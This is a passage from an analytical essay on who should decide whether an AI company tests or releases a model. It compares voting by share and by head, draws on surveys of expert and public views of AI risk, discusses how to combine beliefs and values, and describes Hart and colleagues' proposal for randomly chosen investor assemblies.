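Giving each bystander the right to refuse risk would protect them best, but then no company could release anything and nobody could drive a car. In practice, people consent through governments, which allow some risks and forbid others on their behalf. This gives citizens of the company's home country some say, at least where the law covers the technology, but people elsewhere can't vote for that government.

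### Giving a say to everyone a decision affects

The *all-affected-interests principle*, the broadest basis for inclusion, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this idea with the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Friedman compared corporate charity to a tax on shareholders, but the comparison fits bystanders at least as well, because early release imposes an expected cost of $8 billion on people who did not elect the board.

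It is hard to know whom a decision will affect before it is made. The accident could hurt almost anyone if the company releases its model, but testing the model would prevent the accident, and most of the world would notice nothing. The political theorist Robert Goodin has pointed out that including everyone the decision *might* affect would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

People affected by a decision also don't always seem entitled to a say in it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but they get no vote on it. A rival loses sales when the AI company releases a good model, but hardly anyone thinks the rival should help choose the release date. Applying the principle therefore requires first deciding which interests count, and people disagree about that too.

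Some people also have much more at stake than others. If everyone in the world had one vote and thought only of themselves, bystanders who gained nothing from early release would demand testing whenever any risk remained. Even if the chance of the accident were only 0.01%, they would make the owners give up $5 billion to avoid $80 million of expected harm.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have defended giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, which would avoid this. With $8 billion at stake for bystanders and $5 billion for owners, bystanders would hold 8/13 of the votes, or about 62%, and the company would test. If the chance of the accident were 0.5%, bystanders' stake would be $4 billion, they would hold 44% of the votes, and the company would release. In both cases, the option with the larger total surplus wins. But somebody would have to know the chance of an accident before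 handing out the votes, and that chance is one of the things in dispute.

### Why shareholders usually get the votes

Company law avoids most of these difficulties by giving votes mainly to shareholders. Hart and Zingales defend this by pointing to shareholders' exposure. Another reason, from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, is that shareholders mostly want the same thing.

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, divides the costs of owning a firm into three: bearing its risks, controlling its managers and making decisions collectively. Collective decisions are easier for investors because they can usually agree that they want their shares to be worth more, even if they disagree about other things. Workers have less in common. If a worker-owned company has to close one of its two factories, the workers at each will want to close the other. Worker ownership is therefore easiest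 where all the workers do similar jobs, as the partners in a law firm do.

This is a good argument against dividing the votes among groups that would fight over every decision. But it depends on shareholders caring mainly about money. Once they may also vote on harm to others, a shareholder with a λ of 0.2 and one with a λ of 0.7 can disagree as sharply as workers at rival factories. So the further a company moves from maximizing market value, the less Hansmann's argument supports leaving the choice to shareholders. The argument still applies to most business decisions, because they don't set profit against safety and shareholders can agree on them.

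Hansmann's theory also compares only groups that deal with the firm, such as investors, workers, customers and suppliers. It explains which of them should own the firm, given what it would cost to protect the others by contract. Bystanders have no dealings with the firm, so the theory doesn't show whether they need a vote to be safe.

### Three decisions before any vote

After choosing a ground, the company would still have to turn it into a procedure. Baum examines proposals for AI systems that follow the combined ethical views of society, and finds that their designers must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). A company that consults its stakeholders faces the same three decisions.

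Voting can't settle who has standing, meaning a say in the decision, because somebody must first decide who can vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls it circular to decide standing by appealing to society's combined values, since decisions about standing determine what those values will be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel accepts this point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Developers also settle standing, perhaps without noticing, when they hire people to rate a model's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that training must then generalise from a small group of raters to a much broader population of users.

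Baum's main example is a driverless car, which can go faster to suit its occupants or slower to save energy. In one study, the car's energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. If the car learns its speed only from its occupants, other people affected by its pollution have no say.

Even when everyone agrees whose values count, the result can depend on how those values are measured. A person who drives fast may say on a questionnaire that people should drive slowly, and a designer could treat either the driving or the answer as that person's real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future slightly more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing it at all. Some of the spread came from differences in what people were giving up, but Baum attributes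 much of it to how the studies measured the rates.

Savers would pose the same problem for the AI company. They own whatever their fund holds, so their holdings suggest that they hardly care about harm. If asked to vote, the same people might show a λ of 0.7. Hart and Zingales's model predicts such a gap between people's holdings and their votes.

Nobody can measure some people's views. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter greatly as long as their parents have standing. Future people are less protected, because living people tend to value the future less than the present. They would need a proxy to work out what they would want, and the result would depend on how many votes the proxy casts. A single vote would hardly matter, but a proxy with one vote for each future person could outvote everyone alive. Baum sees a related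 problem in giving standing to AI systems, since anyone able to copy them could make them outnumber people.

Grouping votes can also reverse a result. In 2000 and 2016, the candidate with the most votes nationwide lost the American presidential election because the electoral college groups voters by state. Grouping stakeholders would have similar effects, because if investors, savers and employees each cast one collective vote, a small group counts as much as a large one.

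People who care about the result have a reason to influence the procedure. Baum's examples include giving only allies a say and asking loaded questions. A board that wanted to release the AI company's model could consult only direct investors, citing their property rights. If it wanted to test the model, it could also consult savers, citing fairness. Baum concludes that telling good influence from bad requires an ethical standard from outside the procedure, and that designers might instead choose an ethical view directly.

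If the company chose a view directly, it would avoid a rigged vote, but only the designers would have a say. A more modest remedy is to set the voting rules years before any particular release, when nobody knows which side they will favour. The rules would still reflect somebody's values, but the losers would have less reason to think that the winners had written them to win that particular decision.

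### Votes by share and votes by head

Most companies use one share, one vote, and most democracies use one person, one vote. Suppose financial investors hold 60% of the AI company's shares, founders and employees hold 20%, and people saving through funds hold the remaining 20% and can direct how those shares are voted. In Hart and Zingales's 2017 model, a shareholder votes to wait if λ is above 5/8.

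| Group | Share of votes | λ | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial investors | 60% | 0.2 | Release now |
| Founders and employees | 20% | 0.8 | Test first |
| Fund savers | 20% | 0.7 | Test first |

If each share has one vote, testing gets 40% of the votes and loses. Suppose there are five million savers and ten thousand other people with shares. If each person has one vote, testing gets at least 99.8%. It also wins, by two to one, if each group has one vote. People's opinions and the estimated chance of an accident are the same in all three counts.

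Whether testing loses under share voting depends on how the financial investors count the effect on others. Broccardo and colleagues' later model counts the whole effect. In that model, a financial investor with 15% of the company would weigh a loss of $750 million from waiting against a net gain to others of $3.75 billion, five times as much. With a λ of 0.2, that investor would be indifferent and any financial investor with a smaller stake would vote to test, so testing could win by shares as well. The choice between counting shares and counting heads matters most when a few large holders dominate, or when investors count only their own portion of the harm.

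One advantage of share voting is that people who put in more money have more control over what happens to it. Waiting would cost the financial investors $3 billion and the savers $1 billion, or $200 per saver. A head count would let the savers impose the larger loss on the financial investors, whom they easily outnumber. But under share voting, the financial investors could impose a risk on outsiders who have no vote. A head count of shareholders would help those outsiders only a little, and only if savers happen to care about them or are among them.

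In the nineteenth century, many American companies that ran turnpikes, canals and banks limited the votes of large shareholders instead of counting one vote per share. In *The evolution of shareholder voting rights*, Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler explain these limits as a protection for customers. The shareholders were often local merchants and farmers who needed the road or the bank and didn't want one rich owner to take control and overcharge them. An AI company whose users also own shares, directly or through a pension, would somewhat resemble those firms.

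According to Hansmann, the old limits declined partly because they were easy to evade. A large shareholder could spread shares among friends who would vote as asked. A modern company that gave each shareholder one vote would have the same problem, since a campaign group could buy each of its members a single share. Citizenship is much harder to buy, which is one reason one vote per person works better in a country than in a company. Companies can also depart from both one vote per person and one vote per share, as Anthropic does with its special classes of shares.

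### How staff, experts and the public differ

In the running example, the groups differ only in how much they care about harm. Real groups also differ in what they expect from AI, so the choice of who has a say changes which expectations guide the company.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to Americans and to Anthropic's staff in August 2026. The sample details here come from a summary of the report by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from every department and left their answers unweighted.

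| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Growth in US GDP in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

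The gap on scientific discovery may be somewhat larger than it looks, because Sacher and colleagues left members of the public who answered "don't know" out of the percentages. Between 12% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. But public expectations can change. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

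Staff and the public agree more about the effects of such progress. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore trace the disagreement more to beliefs about AI's abilities than to rival theories of the labour market. New evidence could thus narrow the gap in expectations without changing anyone's λ. But an employee who expects fast progress may want an early release for the benefits or a delay because of the dangers, and the survey doesn't show which.

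Surveys about whether AI will do good show a similar divide. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI experts are more positive than the American public about AI's effect on jobs (73% versus 23%), the economy (69% versus 21%) and medical care (84% versus 44%). Americans are also more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years (64% versus 39%). A summary of Robert Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at the Pew Research Center, describes the contrast between insiders and the public as "night and day".

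Experts know more about the technology, which is a reason to give their forecasts more weight, but they also tend to earn their living from it. A company that gave its staff extra votes for their expertise would be giving extra votes to people with money at stake, and these surveys can't separate the influence of expertise from that of financial interest.

Americans have mixed views of AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 of them in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear was job loss, which 64% shared. Pew found that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

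Americans also distinguish between growth and their own share of it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 adults, conducted for the news site Axios in October 2026. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Total surplus is the same whoever receives it, so it does not capture why someone who expects the economy to grow while their own job disappears would want a say.

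All these surveys of the public cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages, but only with Claude users who agreed to talk to an AI interviewer. The same person was often both hopeful and alarmed. A lawyer in Israel who saved time by using AI to review contracts was afraid of losing the ability to read them alone. An entrepreneur in Nigeria with no savings hoped that using AI better would help them stop living hand to mouth. A six-month delay might hurt that entrepreneur more, relative to what they have, than it would hurt an investor, and neither a vote weighted by shares nor one vote per shareholder would reflect that loss.

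## Separating the size of a risk from the willingness to accept it

A vote records which option people prefer but not why. Two people who disagree about releasing the AI company's model may disagree about how likely an accident is, or they may agree on that and disagree about how much harm to strangers a given profit justifies. If the chance of an accident were 0.5% instead of 1%, even someone with a λ of 1 would favour release. If it were 2%, the λ needed to favour testing would fall from 5/8 to 5/16. Someone who changes sides may therefore have learned something about the model while caring about strangers as much as before.

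Evidence can narrow a disagreement about the chance of an accident, but no test of the model will show that λ should be 0.7. A company that confuses the two kinds of disagreement may vote on something it could have investigated, or keep commissioning research into a question that research can't answer, which allows a reluctant board to put off the decision.

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. In Field's survey of AI experts, those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. The disagreement might therefore shrink if everyone knew the same arguments, although people who already worry are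 more likely to seek those arguments out.

It is hard to infer either people's beliefs or their values from what they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given p(doom) estimates of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews while their companies continue to build AI. They may find such a risk acceptable, or they may believe that rivals would build the same systems less carefully, in which case stopping wouldn't reduce the risk much. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Voters may not care much about the risk, or they may doubt that any politician can help.

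### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People can also disagree about both facts and values and still want the same thing. Suppose A puts the chance of the accident at 0.5% and has a λ of 1, while B puts it at 2% and has a λ of 0.2. Waiting is worth $10 billion to both.

| | Chance of the accident | λ | Profit minus λ times expected harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1 | 15 − 4 = $11 billion | Release |
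| B | 2% | 0.2 | 15 − 3.2 = $11.8 billion | Release |
| Average of A and B | 1.25% | 0.6 | 15 − 6 = $9 billion | Wait |

A and B both favour release, but a company that averaged their estimates and their values would wait. Waiting is better when λ multiplied by the chance of an accident is above 0.625%. This product is 0.5% for A and 0.4% for B, but 0.75% for the company, because the averages combine some of A's concern for strangers with some of B's pessimism.

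The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), is a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life alone. Everyone supports the bridge, but each group would be dismayed if the other's forecast came true.

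The *Pareto principle*, a basic assumption of welfare economics, holds that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin rejects the principle for cases like the bridge. Whoever decides for a group needs a reason, and if reasons can come only from the members, here they conflict. The shared preference therefore leaves open whether to build the bridge, and by the same argument, A and B's shared preference leaves open whether to release the model.

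The company could ask A and B what they would do if the other were right about the facts. A would want to test if the chance were 2%, while B would still want to release if it were 0.5%. Both would favour release below 0.625% and testing above 3.125%. Between those figures they disagree, so evidence that persuaded them both that the chance was 1% would end their agreement. That would be progress, because they would then know that they disagreed about values.

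Overruling such an agreement would be paternalistic if A and B were the only people an accident could hurt. Two people who bet on a horse race also agree for opposite reasons, and most of us think they are entitled to. But an accident would mostly harm strangers, and A and B can't consent on their behalf.

Agreement can be spurious even when nobody disputes the facts. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each will accept the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. So settling the facts would not expose every hidden conflict.

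### Why no average can always respect agreement

A theorem rules out a complete solution to the problem, even with a different way of averaging. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that forms one set of probabilities and one set of values, then chooses the option with the best expected result, as a rational individual would. The group's probabilities must depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values. The group must also hold any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that a procedure can meet all these conditions only if it takes the group's beliefs from one member alone.

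Even that isn't always enough. If the company combined B's 2% estimate with the average λ of 0.6, release would be worth only $5.4 billion, and the company would wait even though both people want it to release. To be sure of never overruling both people, it would have to take its values from B as well.

Most replies to the theorem weaken the requirement to respect unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average both beliefs and values, as in the table. The company would wait, and could explain that A and B's agreement didn't bind it because they disagreed about the chance of an accident.

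Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that ordinary averages of probabilities give inconsistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test of the model reveals a fault that is 100 times more likely to appear if an accident is coming than if it isn't. If A and B each revise their estimates and the company then averages them, it gets 50%. If the company instead revises its earlier average of 1.25%, it gets 56% from the same evidence. Dietrich shows that a group can avoid such inconsistencies by averaging values in the usual way and combining beliefs geometrically, which for two small probabilities means roughly multiplying them and taking the square root.

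The geometric average of 0.5% and 2% is about 1%. With a λ of 0.6, release is then worth $10.2 billion, so the company releases the model. Switching between two respectable ways of averaging has reversed the decision. Dietrich's method can also violate unanimity. If B put the chance at 3%, B would still narrowly favour release, but the geometric average would rise to about 1.2% and the company would wait.

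Another group of economists, the *ex post* school, thinks the decision-maker should take only values from the members. It should respect their unanimous preferences about outcomes but estimate for itself how likely each outcome is. Mongin objects that the school doesn't explain where that estimate should come from. For an AI company the obvious source is experts, and industries that have used dangerous technology for longer more or less do this already.

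### How other industries decide what risk is acceptable

Some regulators set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The stricter limit for the public reflects a judgment about consent, since workers are paid to do a dangerous job and people who live near a chemical plant usually aren't paid to accept the risk.

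A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that would kill many people but is unlikely to kill any particular person. If the $800 billion of harm consisted entirely of deaths, valued at $10 million each, the AI accident would kill 80,000 people. A 1% chance of that accident, spread over the world's 8 billion people, gives each person a 1 in 10 million risk of dying, which is well within the limit. The Health and Safety Executive therefore has a separate guideline for industrial sites, where the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the AI company's 1% covered a single year, it would be 50 times that limit, and the accident would kill far more than 50 people.

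Any such limit must also specify the period it covers and whose risks count toward it. Under many risk frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. One release with a 1% risk is far below that limit, but ten such releases in five years would have a combined risk of 9.6%. If five companies each made two of those releases, no single company would come close to the limit.

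British law also requires employers to reduce risks *so far as is reasonably practicable*. Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law sets no fixed ratio, but suppose an employer may skip a precaution only if it costs more than three times the expected harm. The AI company would then have to test its model unless the chance of an accident was below about 0.2%. Hart and Zingales's most altruistic shareholder, with a λ of 1, would release the model at 0.5%, so this rule is stricter, in effect using a λ of 3. The rule doesn't require the consent of the people at risk, but it partly makes up for that by favouring them over the employer, who profits from the activity.

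A regulator can also compare a new risk with one that people already accept. In a 1969 study, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. The two risks being compared therefore have to be similar in how voluntary they are.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Noetel calculates from forecasters' estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, which would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip, whereas many people an AI accident could hurt would not have chosen the risk, so by Starr's reasoning aviation may be too lenient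 a standard. But the comparison leaves out benefits, and an AI system that cured several common diseases might justify more risk than a flight does.

### How much AI risk people say they would accept

Survey questions that state the probabilities are the most useful for learning about values, because the answers depend less on what people believe about AI. Noetel's team asked whether Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and 80% said they would. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

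On these figures, testing the AI company's model looks well worth the delay. The Australians would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk, or about 2.2 years per point, and the company could remove one point in six months. But the Australians probably had a much larger catastrophe in mind, and their survey answers didn't commit them to an actual delay.

Broader questions mix beliefs with values. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians to choose between two statements. The share choosing "The potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits to society" rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Some may have come to think AI is more dangerous, and others may have become less willing to accept the same danger. The result also doesn't mean that most people want to stop AI altogether. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison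 (2026) surveyed Americans in July, 49.5% disagreed with the statement that it would be wrong to create AI whatever its benefits.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. It asked them separately about the size of the risk and about the chance of a catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, put the acceptable chance below 1%. Another 26% put it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to give a number.

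The practitioners also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Only about half the sample, 56 people, gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than the most they thought society should accept, and 16% put it in the same range. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, which may have attracted people who already worried about AI.

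The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times the number in the national security survey. A person could consistently accept a 1% chance of the smaller catastrophe and refuse a 1% chance of the larger one.

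### Letting experts estimate and stakeholders value

The surveys suggest that experts should estimate the chance of an accident and stakeholders should decide how much risk is worth taking. Members of the public can say what they would give up to avoid a disaster without knowing how to test a language model, and technical expertise doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide what strangers should risk.

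Experts may not agree on an estimate, though. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Averaging such answers can also discard what the experts know. Suppose the AI accident happens if and only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each normally has a 1% chance of failing. One team finds that the first safeguard is broken and reports a 1% risk, because the second has a 1% chance of failing. Another team finds that the second is broken and reports 1% for the same reason. Any average of their estimates is 1%, but the accident is certain because both safeguards are broken.

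Mongin makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, and shows that the error can disappear when people learn one another's conclusions and revise their own. The *Delphi method* does this systematically. In the study IDM describes, experts rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw the others' reasoning and could change their answers. If the two inspection teams did this, they would quickly discover the problem.

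A more serious objection is that experts' values may affect their estimates, and some of the best evidence for this comes from finance. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have the same duty to maximise their investors' returns. Yet Hart and colleagues report that on a hundred environmental and social resolutions at large American companies between 2021 and 2023, the three funds all voted the same way only 31% of the time. Vanguard opposed 72% of the resolutions, BlackRock 45% and State Street 28%. If each fund had voted at random at those rates, all three would have agreed about 20% of the time. BlackRock supported 73% of the resolutions on civil rights and racial equity, and Vanguard supported none. Hart and colleagues argue that differences in the managers' values would produce this pattern, and that random mistakes about a company's value would not.

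The votes don't prove it. They could reflect a consistent difference in belief, since Vanguard's managers may sincerely think that such resolutions hardly ever raise a company's value. The funds also have different clients to please. Hart and colleagues' other example is more direct because it concerns forecasts. While Barack Obama was president, Democratic credit analysts expected faster American growth than Republican analysts did, and the order reversed under Donald Trump. Each side may have sincerely thought its own party's policies worked better, but anyone choosing the analysts would still have partly determined the forecast.

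Hart and colleagues conclude that if values affect estimates, all questions of value are "ultimately questions of values". This goes too far for economic growth, because official statistics eventually show whose forecast was closer. It is more plausible for AI catastrophes, which have no such record. If the AI company releases its model and no catastrophe follows, people who put the risk at 0.5% and people who put it at 2% can both say they were right.

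Philosophers of science have debated a related problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting claims. His reply is a reason to ask experts how probable an accident is rather than whether the model is safe. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an accident and how many years the estimate covers, and those choices affect the probability.

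The company can't remove experts' values, but it can make it harder for experts to deliberately skew their estimates to fit those values. An expert who knows that stakeholders chose a λ of 0.7 can, like a manager, bring about an early release by lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.8%, which is below the threshold for testing. Likewise, stakeholders who already know the estimate is 1% can choose whichever λ gives the result they want. The company should therefore collect the experts' estimates before telling them the threshold, and have stakeholders choose λ before they see the estimates. It should also announce in advance how it will combine estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold, since ordinary and geometric averages can lead to opposite decisions.

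## Collecting informed views

Stakeholders can choose λ sensibly only if they understand what they are choosing. A saver with a few dollars in the AI company would need some idea of what a 1% chance of an accident means, what six months of testing would cost, and who would bear it. The company could poll such people, let each of them direct some votes, have them elect representatives, or draw some at random and give them time to study the question.

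| Method | Who takes part | What they know | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample of everyone | What they knew already | The pollster |
| Pass-through voting | Investors who bother to choose | Mostly what they knew already | The fund manager |
| Elected representatives | Candidates, chosen by whoever votes | What they learn in office | The representatives |
| Random assembly | A random sample of those willing to come | What they learn over several days | The organiser or the members |

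A poll is cheap and can work well when the question is simple. In 2018, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the Dutch pension fund for shop workers, asked members whether it should press companies harder on the United Nations' development goals, and said it would follow the result. Members strongly supported the idea, and the fund acted on it (Cooper, van der Stoep and Bauer, 2024, *Deelnemersdialoog Report*). But when researchers later asked a small group of members whether the fund should invest more or less sustainably in general, two thirds had no opinion.

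### Why most investors don't vote

It can be sensible to have no opinion about one's own pension. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because learning takes time and one vote almost never changes the result. Hart and colleagues think this idea, known as *rational apathy*, is even more compelling for shareholders than for voters, because many people feel a duty to vote in political elections and talk about them with their friends. Someone with an index fund may own shares in 500 companies and feel no such duty towards any of them.

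Each of the AI company's five million savers owns a 25-millionth of it and would lose $200 if it waited. If a saver's chance of deciding a vote is also one in 25 million, the expected effect of their vote on their own money is less than a thousandth of a cent. The expected benefit is much larger for a saver who counts strangers as much as themselves, because waiting leaves everyone together $3 billion better off. A 25-millionth of that is $120, which might justify an evening's reading. But few corporate ballots have that much at stake, and a diversified investor faces hundreds of them a year.

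In *pass-through voting*, a fund casts the votes attached to each investor's share as that investor directs. BlackRock introduced it for institutions such as pension funds. By the end of 2023, institutions with $2.6 trillion could use it, and those with almost $600 billion had signed up. Small investors have shown much less interest. They pick from a short list of ready-made voting policies instead of voting on individual proposals, and the fund manager keeps voting on behalf of anyone who doesn't pick. Only 2% of the small investors to whom Vanguard offered a choice made one, and 40% of those chose to leave their votes with Vanguard, so only about 1.2% took their votes elsewhere. BlackRock and State Street don't publish the equivalent figures.

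Higher take-up might not help much. Many of the policies come from proxy advisers, firms that sell voting recommendations, so power would shift from a few fund managers to a few advisers. Hart and colleagues cite research finding that an adviser's consulting contracts with a company influence its recommendations about that company. The fund manager also decides which policies go on the list. An investor who wanted AI companies to test their models for longer could say so only if somebody had already written a policy supporting that.

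Countries usually cope with uninformed voters by having them elect representatives who study the issues for them. Hart and colleagues expect apathy to make this approach fail for investors too. Investors who won't choose among a handful of policies are unlikely to read candidates' statements, and representatives have little fear of losing office if nobody is watching them.

### How an investor assembly would work

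Hart and colleagues propose instead that a large index fund convene an *investor assembly*, a randomly chosen group of its investors who study a few issues and then tell the fund how to vote. Each member would cast one of 150 votes rather than one of several million, and the fund would pay them $200 a day.

Each investor would get lottery tickets in proportion to the money they have in the fund. If a million investors hold $20,000 each and another million hold $10,000 each, the richer group owns two thirds of the money and so gets 100 of the 150 seats. The draw is also stratified, with quotas within each group. If 70% of the richer group are men, the organisers keep drawing men from that group until 70 have accepted. Nobody can hold more than one seat, and each member has one vote, because Hart and colleagues want members to weigh one another's arguments regardless of how much each has invested.

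The assembly would meet for two weekends each autumn. On the first weekend, members split into 15 groups of ten, reshuffle halfway through and suggest topics, and the whole assembly picks about two. A small committee of members then decides what information everyone needs and which experts should provide it. After a month of reading and online presentations, the members meet again and write voting guidelines. These can be as precise as supporting any cut in carbon emissions that costs up to $100 a ton, or as loose as preventing undue animal suffering. The next year, a new assembly takes over and can tighten any guideline the fund has interpreted too freely.

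Members choose the topics partly to limit self-selection, which Hart and colleagues consider the weakest point of such assemblies. If a fund announced an assembly on animal welfare, animal lovers would be the most likely to accept. High earners are also less likely to give up two weekends for $200 a day, although the extra tickets for large investors should partly offset this. Unlike most governments, a fund can also email all its investors before the draw to ask their views, and then set quotas for opinions as well as for age and gender.

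At first the assembly would only advise, and the fund could overrule it if it explained why in detail. Investors who preferred to vote for themselves could opt out before the draw. Hart and colleagues would initially let them opt out afterwards too, to accommodate people such as devout Catholics who had paid no attention until the assembly endorsed access to abortion. This would let a large investor lobby the assembly and then withdraw its votes if it lost, but Hart and colleagues think the outrage of investors who couldn't opt out of a guideline would be worse.

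The law seems to allow this for ordinary funds. American regulators require a fund to vote in its clients' best interests and have not limited those interests to financial ones. Workplace retirement plans are a harder case because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that the benefits they exist to provide are financial. Legal scholars disagree about how far that ruling reaches.

Cost is a minor obstacle. Hart and colleagues estimate that an assembly of 150 people meeting in person for two weekends would cost about $1.1 million. Vanguard's two S&P 500 funds hold $1.2 trillion, so an investor with $10,000 in them would pay less than a cent a year for the assembly. By comparison, BlackRock employs roughly 70 people to decide how to vote, which would cost $10.5 million at $150,000 each.

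### How many members it needs

An assembly must be large enough to include small groups and to make it unlikely that a minority wins by luck. If a group makes up a fraction x of the investors, the chance that at least one of them is among n members is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

On a panel of 100 members, a group that makes up 5% of investors has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one seat, and a group that makes up 2% has an 86.7% chance. With 150 members, the 2% group's chance rises to 95.2%. It would hold about three seats on average, enough to raise a point but not to win a vote.

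Now suppose that a fraction p of investors support a proposal, and that it passes if more than a fraction q of the members vote for it. If each seat is an independent draw, the number of supporters follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that the proposal passes is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k from just above qn up to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A proposal that 30% of investors support has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a simple majority in an assembly of 100. The danger comes from near ties. For a proposal that 49% support, the formula gives these chances of passing:

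| Votes needed | 100 members | 150 members |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| More than 55% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| More than 60% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Hart and colleagues use the same formula but report somewhat different results. For 150 members they give 34.3%, 4.8% and 0.1%, which makes the larger assembly look more reliable than it is. At a simple majority, the extra 50 people add little reliability. Most of the improvement comes from raising the threshold, and they choose 150 members and a 60% threshold.

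The higher threshold makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a proposal that most investors support, more common. In an assembly of 150, a proposal that 55% of investors support would get more than 60% of the votes only about 9% of the time, and one that 60% support would do so slightly less than half the time. Hart and colleagues accept this because they think a new institution should above all avoid imposing things that most people oppose. But the higher threshold gives a large advantage to whatever happens if the assembly agrees on nothing.

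### Expertise and capture

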